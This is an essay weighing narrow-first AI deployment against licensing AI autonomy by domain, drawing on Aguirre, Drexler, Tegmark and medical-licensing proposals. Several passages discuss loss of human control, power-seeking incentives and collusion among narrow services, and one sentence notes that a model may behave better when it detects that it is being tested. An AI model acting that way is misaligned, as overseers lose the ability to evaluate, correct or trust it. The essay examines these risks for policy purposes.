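# Should superhuman AI be deployed in narrow domains before general AI is deployed?

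## The proposal and its terms

A narrow artificial intelligence (AI) system does one task or a small family of tasks. Examples include AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins, and the software that steers a robotaxi. A general system does a wide range of tasks, including ones its makers did not plan for. The large language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are familiar examples. Some researchers, company heads and regulators think systems that beat people at one thing should be deployed well before systems that can do nearly anything.

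The proposal is roughly that a system may act alone in a domain once it demonstrably outperforms people there, but permission to act alone in general has to wait. A hospital that followed this rule would let a program report on one type of scan without a doctor's signature if the program had outperformed doctors on that type. It would still require a signature for every other type, however clever the program seemed in conversation.

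In this debate, autonomy means acting without a person approving each decision. Superhuman means better than a stated group of people, on a stated measure, in a stated domain, and a claim that omits any of these is hard to check. A driving system that crashes less often than the average motorist is superhuman relative to that average, but it could still be worse than a sober, experienced driver on a dry road.

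### Three versions of the proposal

People who favour "narrow AI first" can mean quite different policies by it. The most restrictive is to build only narrow systems. The physicist Anthony Aguirre comes close to this position in *Keep the Future Human* (2025), where he argues that governments should prevent AI that combines autonomy, generality and greater-than-human intelligence. But he would allow general systems that stay at about human level, and he accepts that humanity might one day choose to build something more powerful.

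At least one large developer has adopted similar language. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025) describes Microsoft AI's goal as systems that "tend towards the domain specific", with restrictions on their autonomy. Suleyman expects these systems to pose "less severe alignment or containment challenges", meaning that it should be easier to make them care about people's interests and to keep them secure and under control. Yet the first application Suleyman lists, a companion that helps everyone learn, act and be productive, is hard to describe as domain specific.

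Another version is to release narrow systems first and general ones later. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, expressed something like this view in an interview, *Demis Hassabis on our AI future*, saying that, given the choice, he would have kept AI "in the lab for longer and done more things like AlphaFold". He was expressing regret more than proposing a plan, and DeepMind went on to release Gemini. Anyone who proposes this as a plan would need to explain what the wait is for, whether better methods of control or institutions able to use them, and how people would know it was over. The phrase "narrow-first strategy" covers both this policy and the previous one, since each puts superhuman narrow systems before general ones or in place of them.

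Licensing by domain, by contrast, would allow general systems to exist but restrict where they may act alone. The closest worked-out mechanism is the "autonomy certificate" proposed in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025). A developer would give an outside body a working system and evidence of how much it involves its user. The body would test the system and certify the highest level of autonomy at which it may run with a specific model, set of tools and environment. The developer would have to renew the certificate after giving the system a new tool or moving it to a different environment. Licensing by domain, as the term is used here, would also require the system to do the job better than people, a condition the certificates do not include.

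These policies would treat the same model very differently. Suppose a general model, already superhuman at much else, passes the best driving test anyone can devise. Someone who wants only narrow systems would say nobody should have built it. Someone who wants narrow systems first would keep it in the laboratory for now, however well it drives. A licensing authority would let it drive but would still require a human to sign off before it prescribed a drug or moved money.

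A milder version of the proposal applies to buyers. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which draws its lessons from policing, recommends that public agencies prefer a narrow tool whenever they have the data and expertise to build one, and that they record their reasons when they choose a general system. It argues that narrow tools are easier to assure because developers can test them against a bounded task, using defined data and measurable outputs. The rule does not forbid general systems, and an agency could satisfy it with a paragraph of justification.

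### Autonomy, generality and competence

Discussions of "powerful AI" tend to conflate three properties that can vary separately. Aguirre draws them as three overlapping circles: autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of scope), and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). Aguirre defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the central region, where a system is high on all three. In March 2025, Aguirre placed only humans in that region.

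Everything outside the middle is a candidate for what Aguirre calls tool AI, which stays under human control because it lacks at least one of the three properties. Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future*, the web version of a chapter of the same essay, gives an example for each circle. A bot that bids in auctions is autonomous but has little of the other two properties. A small language model is general but not very able or independent. DeepMind's AlphaGo is extremely able, but only at the board game Go. Systems with two of the properties are more useful and more dangerous, and Aguirre thinks they would take major efforts to manage. Tool AI can still be unsafe. Aguirre compares it to a chainsaw, which can take your leg off but, unlike a pet tiger, has no inclinations of its own.

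AlphaFold is highly competent at predicting protein structures but has neither autonomy nor generality. A robotic lawn mower has plenty of autonomy but hardly any competence or generality. Both are easy to control. A future self-driving car that outperforms any human driver would have high autonomy and competence, but the risk of losing control of it would still be negligible because of its low generality.

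Much of the case for narrow systems rests on the claim that they lack the abilities needed to cause a loss of control. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. To cause this against resistance, a system would need abilities such as evading oversight, persuading people, getting hold of money and computers, or breaking into networks. Learning to merge onto a motorway gives a system none of these abilities. Aguirre makes the same point with chess: a top program plays moves that no human could predict, but it will not generally do anything except play chess. With a general model, the range of abilities is also unpredictable. OpenAI trained GPT-4 to produce text, and it turned out to have many abilities that the company had neither predicted nor intended.

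*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) is a little more guarded. It accepts that narrow autonomous systems might be safe to operate if limits on their capabilities make the risk of losing control "negligible", but it does not put that risk at zero, and it warns that narrow systems could collude with one another. The condition also covers only loss of control, so a self-driving car could meet it and still run somebody over.

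The three circles also leave out how much of the world a system can reach. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, call this efficacy, which they define as how much a system can change its surroundings, weighted by how much those surroundings matter. They scored four systems, all of them old by now, from 0 to 5 on four scales. Three of the scales bear on the proposal, and the other measures how complex a goal the system can pursue.

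| System | Autonomy | Generality | Efficacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Waymo robotaxi | 4 | 2 | 4 |

The scores are the judgement of two people, but the pattern is useful. The robotaxi is the most autonomous of the four and can do the most physical damage, but it is less general than a 2022 chatbot. The two language models have the same generality, and the one with tools scores higher on efficacy because it can operate a computer directly. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel add that a single underlying model's profile may vary hugely with the tools and surroundings its users give it. The table does not score competence separately, and AlphaGo gets some of the lowest marks even though it plays Go better than any person.

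Their autonomy scale adapts one that the Society of Automotive Engineers drew up for cars. On the original scale, a Level 4 vehicle does all the driving under specific conditions without needing a driver to step in, and a Level 5 vehicle does so under all conditions. The industry calls the specific conditions the "operational design domain", which covers the roads, weather, speeds and other circumstances the makers designed the system for. The counterpart in medicine is "intended use", which covers the medical purpose, users and patients for which a regulator has authorised a device. Both terms make the vague word "domain" specific enough that an inspector could check it.

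Autonomy is also different from competence, though the two are easy to confuse. Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which a system's designers intend it to run without its user's involvement, and they treat it as a design choice. Their scale names five roles for the user, from least to most autonomy for the system: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. A mediocre system running unattended therefore has more autonomy than a brilliant one that must consult its user before each step. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks, so a high score may show how well a system works without showing how far people should let it run unattended.

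### What a limit can limit

Suppose a drug company wants a general model to help its chemists and do nothing else. It has three places to put the fence.

Developers can keep a deployment narrow by limiting what the model can do, who may use it, and what it can access. They can leave material on a subject out of the training data so that the model does not learn it (data filtering), train a finished model further to remove an ability it already has (unlearning), or train a system for a single task. The company can also give accounts only to vetted staff. Access limits determine which files the model can read, which programs it can run, and whether it can send instructions to a laboratory robot.

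"Access" is ambiguous here because it can mean either which staff can log in or which machinery the model can operate. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses the second sense and treats limits on access as separate from limits on autonomy. An example from Feng and colleagues shows why. A system whose only tool is a calculator has almost no access, yet it may run in the background all day without anyone checking its sums. Another system may have dozens of tools but ask permission before using any of them.

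These limits fail in different ways. If a model truly lacks an ability, a stolen copy lacks it too. Rules about who can use the model stop working once a password or the model itself leaks. Limits on tools restrict what the software can do, but a person can still carry out the model's advice by hand. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* similarly notes that harmful users can exploit a system with very little autonomy, and that well-meaning users can act on bad advice.

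Companies already restrict what highly capable systems may do. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, describe a scheme at the oil company ExxonMobil that rates what a system can do separately from what it is allowed to do. They compare the system to an employee who knows how to do a job but still needs approval. What a system may do depends largely on whether people can undo its mistakes. They count a coding system that saves its changes to a version-controlled archive as reversible, but not one that sends commands to a chemical plant. A less capable system may also get more freedom within a tight boundary.

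Such a scheme does not change the model itself. Many specialised products are built on a foundation model, a large general model that companies adapt for more specific uses. A medical assistant made this way may have a narrow label and narrow permissions while the underlying model can still write software or argue about politics. Unlike AlphaFold, which is narrow because of how it was made, the assistant is narrow because of the limits placed around it. Whether that makes it a narrow system is one of the points on which the two camps misunderstand each other.

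### The points in dispute

As of December 2026, the strongest publicly available models are general, and they work as agents, using software tools to pursue a task over many steps. Some narrow systems, such as robotaxis, also act autonomously. Taken literally, a narrow-first strategy would now require companies to withdraw general models they already sell, or at least to stop before releasing stronger ones. Licensing by domain could instead begin with existing systems.

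The disagreement comes down to four questions. The first is whether a model's abilities can be separated. Approving a model only for driving achieves little if it can still use its other skills, and a specialised product built on a foundation model is narrow only to the extent that its makers have removed or blocked the model's other abilities. If competence at one hard task tends to bring competence at many others, the idea of a separate domain starts to lose its meaning.

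Under the rule, a system gets autonomy only if evidence shows that it outperforms humans. To find out whether it does, somebody has to choose which humans to compare it with, collect enough cases to catch rare disasters, and make sure the test resembles the conditions of use, such as a street or a hospital ward.

Keeping an AI system narrow addresses the risk of losing control of it but doesn't prevent misuse, since a program that only designed poisons would be as narrow as AlphaFold.

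The order of narrow systems first and general ones later may not last, because a company that holds back a general system loses money for as long as rivals sell theirs. Suleyman wants the restrained kind of superintelligence to win, but he concedes that less safe kinds may be able to "develop faster and operate more freely". He calls this a collective action problem that companies and governments would have to solve together.

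## The case for building specialised systems and withholding general ones

Most people who want to hold back general AI still want plenty of other AI. They argue that the benefits people hope for, such as new drugs and safer roads, come from particular tasks, so specialised systems can deliver most of them. Seeking power over anything else would do little to help a system perform one bounded task, and if the system fails, the damage stays within its domain. Society can also build general systems later if it waits, but it may never recover if it loses control of one.

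Not every supporter accepts all of these claims. Some of the best-known arguments for specialised AI come from people who do not want to ban general AI.

### What people want from AI

Max Tegmark (2024), in *The Hopium Wars*, argues that tool AI could provide almost everything people are currently excited about getting from AI, such as better medicine, fewer road deaths, cleaner energy and customised education. In *Keep The Future Human*, Aguirre argues that the world should give powerful tools to the nuclear physicists and medical researchers it already has, rather than build "a server farm full of a million digital geniuses". He notes that AlphaFold took about a hundred-thousandth as much computation as GPT-4, so even a tight limit on the size of models would allow systems like it.

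Drexler (2019) gives a more general reason in *Reframing Superintelligence*. People value an AI system for what it does, such as driving a car or proving a theorem, and no single job needs every ability. Customers who want new things from AI need someone or something that can keep producing new specialised systems, rather than one system that can already do everything.

The argument is weakest for jobs without a clearly limited scope. An AI tutor that can answer whatever a curious child asks is close to a general system, yet education is on Tegmark's list. Driving looks much narrower, but Aguirre concedes that a self-driving car needs extensive knowledge of the real world to become reliable enough. He suggests a compromise in which a developer uses half of a fixed amount of computing power for general training and half for a few specialities. The resulting system would be superhuman at those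 specialities and nearly human at everything else, making it far more general than AlphaFold.

### Specialists as better or cheaper products

If specialised systems also worked better than general ones, we would lose less by withholding the general ones. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that specialised systems do work better. They start from the No Free Lunch theorem, that no learning algorithm works best on every problem. A developer with a fixed amount of energy has less for each task as the number of tasks grows. Training a model on several tasks at once can also make it worse at some of them, because the tasks compete for the same capacity. Goldfeder and colleagues therefore favour separate systems for tasks such as protein folding and laundry.

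The theorem proves less than this suggests, because it covers every possible problem, including countless ones with no pattern to learn, whereas the tasks people pay for have a lot in common. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that training on related tasks can help. They also point out that some large models send each query to a specialised subset of their own parameters, so a company can sell one general product made up of specialised parts.

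Their goal is superhuman adaptable intelligence, which they define as a system that can learn to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and at useful tasks that humans can't. They would measure it by how fast it picks up new skills, and they expect it to benefit from a world model, an internal simulation that lets it plan. Aguirre would count such a system as highly general and highly capable, and its planning might well make it autonomous too. The paper favours specialisation as a way to build such a system, so it offers little support to anyone who wants to avoid building one.

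Someone can want narrow systems first and still think general ones are possible. Hassabis, for example, wished for more work like AlphaFold before general products, but he rejects LeCun's claim that human intelligence is not really general. Goldfeder and colleagues report that he thinks a brain can learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data.

Belova, Kansal and colleagues (2026), in *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI*, worry mainly about electricity use, cost and shallow reasoning. They propose "societies" of small language models, each an expert in one field. To train an expert, developers would build a knowledge graph, a map of the field's facts and the relations between them, and then generate exercises by following chains of links through it. Three of the group's members or collaborators had tried this in medicine, training a model of 32 billion parameters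 on about 24,000 such exercises. The model beat larger general models on a test of 3,675 questions from 15 areas of medicine. It also handled longer chains of reasoning than those in its training exercises. The group has applied for patents on parts of the method.

Belova and colleagues would choose among models by maximising a ratio:

performance in the domain ÷ (lifetime energy use + λ × economic cost)

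Here λ sets how heavily cost counts in a given deployment, and the ratio has no term for danger. They do argue briefly that a society of experts would be easier to inspect and govern than one large model, because an engineer could trace a failure to a particular expert or to the way the experts were coordinated. But they would often make an expert by further training a small general model such as Llama, so the expert, like other products built on a foundation model, may keep abilities outside its field.

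### Services instead of agents

The claim that narrow systems have little reason to seek power comes mainly from Drexler, who wrote at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Much of the writing on advanced AI at the time described a single agent that improves itself until it is far more intelligent than people and then pursues its own goal. Drexler instead proposed "comprehensive AI services". Each service performs a task for a client, such as translating a page, designing an engine or criticising someone else's design. Some services would develop new ones on request, so the collection could grow to perform nearly every task people wanted done, at a superhuman level.

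If AI can automate any human task, and AI research consists of human tasks, then AI can speed up AI research one task at a time. One system might search for better network designs while another writes tests, and neither has to rewrite itself. Drexler concludes that developers could have the rapid progress people associate with a self-improving agent without building one. He thought the practical incentives to build such an agent were "surprisingly weak". The current market for agents is some evidence against that view, but it doesn't refute it, because his scheme allows agents with bounded tasks.

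Separating development from use also gives developers more ways to keep control. A translation service does not need the tools for building AI, and its developers can test the finished version before release. They can limit the information it receives, reset its memory between jobs, or train a smaller copy that holds less information. They can also use competing systems to check its work.

The usual reason to expect an AI system to seek power is that nearly any long-term goal is easier to reach with more money, more computers and nobody able to switch the system off. Drexler replies that this argument applies to goals with no definite limit in scope or time. A translation system's job ends when it returns the page. Acquiring more computers would only make it slower and more expensive, so training it for quality and efficiency discourages it from acquiring them. Making the system more intelligent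 does not change this, because it can apply any amount of intelligence to a small job.

The better argument for narrow systems is about the task a system performs rather than how much it knows. Some people argue that a narrow system is safe because it has no broad picture of the world. That is true of a chess program, but Drexler does not rely on it, and I think he is right, because keeping systems ignorant would make many of them bad at their jobs. The best possible translator would know a great deal of history, psychology and chemistry. Drexler also points out that a driving system that learned only from roads would seldom see a child chase a ball, which happens all the time in playgrounds.

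It is less clear how well this argument applies to today's models. Drexler assumes that training for a task focuses a system on that task. A large language model learns many skills together, so only the user's request limits it to a particular task, and the next user can request a different one. Drexler himself warns that learning human-like skills through open-ended experience brings "unique risks". His report contains no original experiments. It shows that developers could build very capable systems without open-ended goals, but not that they will.

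### Failures that stay in their domain

A narrow domain limits the kinds of damage a system can do. If AlphaFold gets a protein wrong, a laboratory may waste months of work, but AlphaFold will not also steal the laboratory's money. The amount of damage can still be large, since a fault in driving software can kill people in many cities.

A narrow domain should also make faults easier to find and correct. Drexler gives the example of a fleet of self-driving cars that pool their experience. If developers promptly correct the cause of each new error, a given car in a fleet of 10,000 has at most a one in 10,000 chance of being the one to encounter it. This bound doesn't hold if other cars encounter the error before developers correct it, as could happen if a faulty update reached the whole fleet at once.

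Belova and colleagues argue that a society of different experts is less exposed to this problem, because the others keep working when one fails. That seems right if the experts really are different, but experts trained from the same base model may share its blind spots.

### The case for waiting

Aguirre argues for waiting because rushing could be the worse mistake. If people wait and general AI has some great benefit that tools can't supply, they can still build it once somebody has shown that it is safe, and almost everyone will enjoy the benefit a little later. If they rush and lose control, they may not get to try again. On Keep The Future Human, he admits that waiting will delay cures for diseases and calls this "a real cost". It falls mostly on people who are ill now, some of whom will die before the cures arrive. The argument also assumes that the wait will end and that rivals will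 wait too.

Aguirre wants developers to hold off on building general AI, as well as on deploying it. He considers it dangerous to build a system first and decide about safety afterwards, because a company that has spent heavily on one will be under enormous pressure to use it, and someone may leak or steal the model.

One objection to withholding general AI is that China would not wait. Tegmark responds by criticising what Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, calls an "entente" strategy, in which a coalition of democracies would develop powerful AI first, use it to secure military superiority, and share the benefits with countries that join. Tegmark says this strategy treats the contest as an arms race, in which the winner ends up better off than the loser. He calls the contest a "suicide race" because he thinks people are closer to building general AI than to controlling it, so both sides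 lose whoever finishes first. If he is right, each government has a selfish reason to restrain its own companies. The United States and China could each adopt safety standards for AI, as they have for drugs and aircraft, and later press other countries to follow.

This argument depends on the premise that developers could not control what they build. If they could, finishing first would be worth a lot, and they would again have a reason to race. Tegmark considers it highly unlikely that anyone will solve the control problem in time if companies simply keep scaling up their models, and he challenges those who disagree to publish a plan. His judgement is informed, but many of the people he is arguing with also work in the field.

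Tegmark wants numerical safety standards for general AI. He notes that approval requires a failure rate below one in a million per hour for a jet engine, and a meltdown risk below one in a million per year for a nuclear reactor. He argues that general AI should have to meet a comparable standard and, like an unapproved drug, stay off the market until it does. Because building it could itself be dangerous, he would apply the standard to development as well as sale. He thinks it will be worth waiting another couple of decades if necessary.

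Critics object that tool AI only looks safer, because gaining power may still help a system used as a tool do its task, and a tool under complete human control can still do terrible harm. Tegmark replies that he defined tool AI as AI people can control. He says regulators would prohibit the release of any system without a quantitative guarantee of control, and the company would have to supply the evidence. He compares controllable but dangerous tools to plastic explosives, noting that the law already limits who can use those and how. Another critic objects that a helpful assistant could write the code for an uncontrollable system. Tegmark answers that reasonable standards would presumably ban fully unrestricted assistants of that power and allow more limited ones.

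This reply is consistent, but it makes tool AI safe by definition. The protection comes entirely from the test, and a general agent that passed it would count as a tool. Tegmark's plan would therefore withhold uncontrollable systems, whether general or narrow. In practice it favours narrow systems because he thinks nobody yet knows how to guarantee control of general AI.

### Limits, liability and guarantees

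Aguirre (2025) sets out more detailed rules in *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of his essay, and separates what governments should prohibit from what they should manage. The prohibition would mainly cover runaway progress to superintelligence. Powerful general systems already exist and have many grey areas, so he would have strong institutions manage them.

The prohibition would consist of two caps on computation. A developer could use at most 10^27 floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic, to train a model, and could run it at no more than 10^20 operations per second. Aguirre estimates that a hundredth of that speed takes about 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. In March 2025 the training cap was higher than any existing system had needed, so it would have stopped the next generations of models but allowed the current one. He chose computation because regulators can measure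 it and few companies make the necessary chips, which should help with enforcement.

Aguirre acknowledges that the caps have weaknesses. Computation is only a proxy for capability, which is only a proxy for risk. Developers also learn to reach the same performance with less computation. In image recognition, the amount needed has fallen by a factor of 2.5 each year. If that rate held for the most capable systems, then after five years developers could match a model trained at the cap with about a hundredth of the computation. Aguirre accepts that a fixed limit would then not be useful for very long. He also thinks that caps at this level probably would not prevent a general AI capable of severe disruption.

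Aguirre also proposes stricter liability for companies that build or operate systems that are highly autonomous, general and capable. These companies would face strict liability, so they would have to pay for harm their systems did even if they had not been careless. Liability would also be joint and several, which means that any responsible company could be made to pay for all of the harm and then have to settle the shares with the others. Executives could be personally liable for gross negligence, and the worst cases could bring criminal penalties. A developer could return to ordinary liability by showing that its system was weak, narrow, passive, well below the computing caps, or guaranteed to be safe and controllable. Aguirre hopes these rules would lead companies not to build general AI until they could make it trustworthy.

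Licensing would be based on the same three properties. In the table below, a safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the risk is acceptably low.

| Tier | Which systems it covers | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Weak in autonomy, generality and intelligence | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Possibly a safety case, depending on risk and use |
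| 2 | Strong in two | Registration | Approved safety case and independent audits |
| 3 | Strong in all three | Approval of a safety and security plan | Guaranteed limits on risk, and a kill switch that nobody can remove |
| 4 | Above either computing cap | Prohibited | Prohibited |

By these definitions AlphaFold belongs in tier 1, and a self-driving car that matched expert drivers would belong in tier 2. General agents that perform at expert level would seem to belong in tier 3, because Aguirre counts a system as autonomous if someone could easily make it so. Aguirre would also move some narrow systems, such as an expert system for virology, up a tier. Tier 3 is very demanding, but the absolute prohibition applies only above the caps, and an international agreement could lift it.

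Aguirre defines a guarantee as the probability of some event, together with a reason to believe that probability. The strongest reason would be a mathematical proof, for example that a person can always shut the system down. In 2025 engineers could prove such properties of fairly short programs, and he expected AI to extend the method to much larger ones. AI has become far better at writing proofs since then. The remaining difficulty is defining "under human control" precisely enough to prove that a system meets the definition, which is much harder for a system that deals with people than for an off switch.

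Aguirre is cautious about whether the plan would work. A heading on Keep The Future Human describes tools as "(probably, in principle) manageable", and he answers whether people can manage them with "a clear...maybe". Even tools would help criminals, displace workers and manipulate their users. He also limits his optimism to tools about as powerful as the best systems of early 2025, and general models have since moved well past those. He admits that pushing hard on one of the three properties tends to raise the others, and that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous.

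### Whether narrow services add up to a general system

Suppose a company owns a thousand specialised systems and puts a program in front of them that splits each request into parts and sends each part to the right system. The customer sees one assistant that can do nearly anything. If the combination counts as a general system, a policy of building only narrow systems could produce the kind of system it was meant to avoid.

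Drexler says that the collection has general intelligence, and that the "C" in comprehensive AI services (CAIS) is effectively equivalent to the "G" in AGI. A finished version would include a service that coordinates the others and presents them through a seamless interface. But he denies that the collection must behave as a single agent with a single goal. A client can ask one service to criticise a competitor's proposal, which would make no sense if the two were one agent. He also argues that developers can prevent collusion by building services as fixed functions, which always give the same output for the same input and so cannot negotiate with other services or adapt to their purposes.

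Drexler does not claim that developers will always stick to specialised services. Somebody could combine services into a fully general agent, and agent-like behaviour could also emerge unintentionally from interactions between services. He sees "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, and expects people to build the agents eventually unless something prevents them.

Aguirre draws on Drexler's model and gives a similar answer, with more emphasis on supervision. None of the components would be close to AGI, and only the composite system would be both highly general and highly capable. People would keep control of it because they could monitor the components and follow how they worked together. He concedes that AI systems could communicate more efficiently in ways people find harder to understand. He says human understanding should take priority, though a company in a hurry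 might disagree.

Belova and colleagues describe how such a composite might work. A small general-purpose language model receives a question about, say, diabetic kidney disease and queries specialised systems for diabetes, kidneys, the heart and drugs, some of which need answers from others first. These systems can also query one another, and a final stage checks their conclusions against medical guidelines. Belova and colleagues expect the composite to approach the breadth of AGI as developers add specialised systems and improve the coordination between them. A person would remain in charge of irreversible actions, such as giving a drug.

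So all three accept that narrow services can together perform a general range of tasks when coordinated. Whether the resulting system is also autonomous depends on the coordinator. A chemist might ask for a molecule, read the proposal and decide whether to have it made. A company might instead tell the coordinator to make as much money as possible and leave it running. Both systems could use identical narrow services, and each service could have passed its own safety test. Drexler singles out "money-maximizers" of this kind as a particularly difficult problem.

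Rules applied to each component separately would miss the difference. Under Aguirre's liability scheme, every specialist could qualify as narrow even if the assembled system did not. His method of counting computation helps a little, because it adds up the training of every network that contributes to an output, so a company couldn't escape the cap by splitting a large model into pieces. But if AlphaFold took a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's computation, a thousand systems of its size would together take only a hundredth, far below the cap. A regulator would have to assess the assembled system, starting with the goal its owner has given the coordinator and how much it can do before a person has to approve.

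## The case for granting autonomy one domain at a time

Supporters of licensing by domain would regulate only what an AI is permitted to do. A licence to renew blood pressure prescriptions at one clinic would apply equally to a program built for that job, a general model, or a thousand specialist programs directed by a coordinator.

Most of the detailed proposals come from medicine. ALEC's *Clinical AI Services Act*, a model bill from a group that drafts laws for American states, would cover a clinical service whether an app, a robot or a telehealth system delivered it. The Cicero Institute, the think tank behind a similar bill, argues in *Unleashing Clinical AI* that states should classify "the delivery of the service" and not regulate software that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has already approved.

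### Licensing software like a doctor

People also have general abilities, and regulators license them for specific jobs. An aviation authority tests whether a pilot can fly, and for large aircraft it tests each type separately. It does not try to remove the pilot's other abilities, such as picking locks or trading shares. Drivers and doctors get licences in much the same way. On this view, a model's other abilities are not a reason to refuse it a licence for one job.

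In *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, Bressman, Shachar and Stern (2025) propose applying the idea to generative AI. According to a summary by Penn LDI, a health economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania, an AI system would take national board exams and then serve a supervised "residency". Its licence would specify which functions it may perform, for which patients, and with how much autonomy. Each hospital would choose which of those functions to allow. The developer would rerun the tests every year, and a board could put the system on probation or revoke its licence.

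In April 2026, Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel published a proposal for licensing medical AI. Bergman told Penn LDI that a system would have to score at or above the median of recent human candidates on all three steps of the US medical licensing exam. After a supervised period somewhere such as a rural clinic that had lost its doctors, it might get a licence, lasting a year or two, to take histories and recommend next steps but not to prescribe. Bergman thinks reviewing models before release is the wrong level of oversight for medicine, because "clinical risk lives at the deployment layer".

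Separate licences also let an authority use evidence from one domain before it has evidence from others. A year of supervised triage shows a lot about how well a system does triage but almost nothing about how well it would do surgery, so the authority can decide whether to allow autonomous triage without having to guess about surgery.

A regulator can also withdraw one permission and leave the others in place. In 2023 California suspended the permits of the robotaxi company Cruise, while Wolf Street noted that its competitor Waymo could still operate. But withdrawing a permission only stops further harm, and someone must still be able to do the work the AI was doing. Bressman lists the "deskilling or never-skilling" of clinicians among the risks of medical AI. Politics can also be an obstacle. *Regulating Robotaxis* (2026) argues that governments find it easier to regulate a few fleet owners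 than millions of drivers, but that new requirements will become harder to impose as robotaxis become popular.

Exams designed for people also leave out things that nearly everyone can do. No driving examiner checks whether the candidate can tell a child from a picture of a child on the side of a bus. Software may master the harder skills an exam tests and still fail at these easier ones, so its test would have to cover much that a human's does not. The supervised period in both medical proposals helps catch such failures, but only in the cases that come up during it.

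### Regulating use instead of models

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a more general reason to concentrate on how AI is used. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and distinguish between inventing methods, building products with them and adopting those products. Each stage has its own limits on speed, so they expect the largest economic effects to take decades. In a later restatement in their newsletter of the same name, they say that benefits and risks arise "when AI is deployed, not when it is developed", and that most effort should focus on that stage. Malpractice liability, professional codes and device regulation, for example, already discourage doctors from handing their decisions to ChatGPT. A model cannot remove these limits by improving its own design,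 because they are outside it.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but think human and organisational change will determine how quickly it has effects. They also criticise people who defend existing arrangements for their own sake, citing resistance to self-driving cars "despite their being safer than humans".

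None of this is a proposal for licences. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan oppose letting governments decide which models companies may release. They are wary of rules that take effect before anyone has shown harm, that burden toolmakers for what other people do, or that bypass normal lawmaking. A licence to treat patients also takes effect in advance, but it falls on whoever provides the treatment, and a legislature can create it through normal lawmaking, so most of their objections don't apply to it.

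Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that any argument based on slow adoption has a limit, because an attacker can cause harm without waiting for an organisation to adopt AI. Licensing has the same limit, since an attacker would not apply for a licence. Kapoor and Narayanan would address misuse through what they call resilience, which includes screening orders for synthetic DNA and helping hospitals and power grids find weaknesses in their software.

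Licensing by domain might also miss how AI companies use AI internally. The Singapore Consensus, an agenda for AI safety research, reports that leading developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI inside their own organisations (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026). Licences would cover this use only if lawmakers counted AI research as a domain.

### What a proof of superiority must contain

If a company says its software is better than doctors and should work alone, a licensing authority would first need to know which doctors. Bergman's median candidate is a reasonable standard for a clinic whose patients would otherwise wait weeks or drive for hours, but a poor one for a teaching hospital, where the software would displace specialists. The fairest comparison is usually with whoever would otherwise do the work, with their usual AI help. Where the average includes people already considered unfit,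 such as drunk drivers, a careful human is a better standard than an average one. Requiring the software to beat the best human would be safer still, but it could keep out a system that would help most patients.

The company should measure whether patients get better, because exam marks show only what a system knows. It should weight errors by severity, since a simple count treats a missed cancer the same as a misspelt name. It should also report results separately for groups such as children, because a system can be better overall but worse for them.

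Good test results may also depend on the conditions of the test. Bergman cites the Epic Sepsis Model, a hospital warning tool, as proof that a vendor's good results do not guarantee good results with another hospital's patients. Bengio and colleagues also want tests that still work when a model can detect that it is being tested. Such a model may behave better during the test than in ordinary use, which is one reason to give more weight to months of supervised work than to an exam.

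The authority also has to decide how much evidence is enough. If software makes no serious errors in *n* independent cases, the authority can be 95% confident that its true rate of serious errors is below about 3/*n*. To show a rate below one in 10,000, the company would need about 30,000 cases without a serious error. Medical AI often reaches the market with much weaker evidence. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) reports that randomised trials supported fewer than 2% of the AI devices that the FDA had cleared.

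All this evidence is about one version of the software used in one way, so a licence should be equally specific, like the autonomy certificates that Feng and colleagues propose. After release, the company would have to keep reporting errors and test each significant update. The licence should state in advance the error rate at which it would be suspended.

### Keeping a person in the loop

A system without a licence would still need a person to approve its decisions. Many doctors want to keep this requirement however good the systems become. John Whyte, the head of the American Medical Association, says in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), "Physicians have to be in the loop." People who defend this requirement on safety grounds usually assume that a doctor with an AI system does at least as well as either would alone.

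Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, tested that assumption by pooling 370 results from 106 experiments that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. They measured differences in performance with Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the gap between two averages divided by the spread of individual results. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23.

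When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46, but when the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse by 0.54.

In one of the pooled studies, people got the same type of help on different tasks from AI that was 73% accurate. People spotting fake hotel reviews scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept all its answers. People identifying birds scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the AI.

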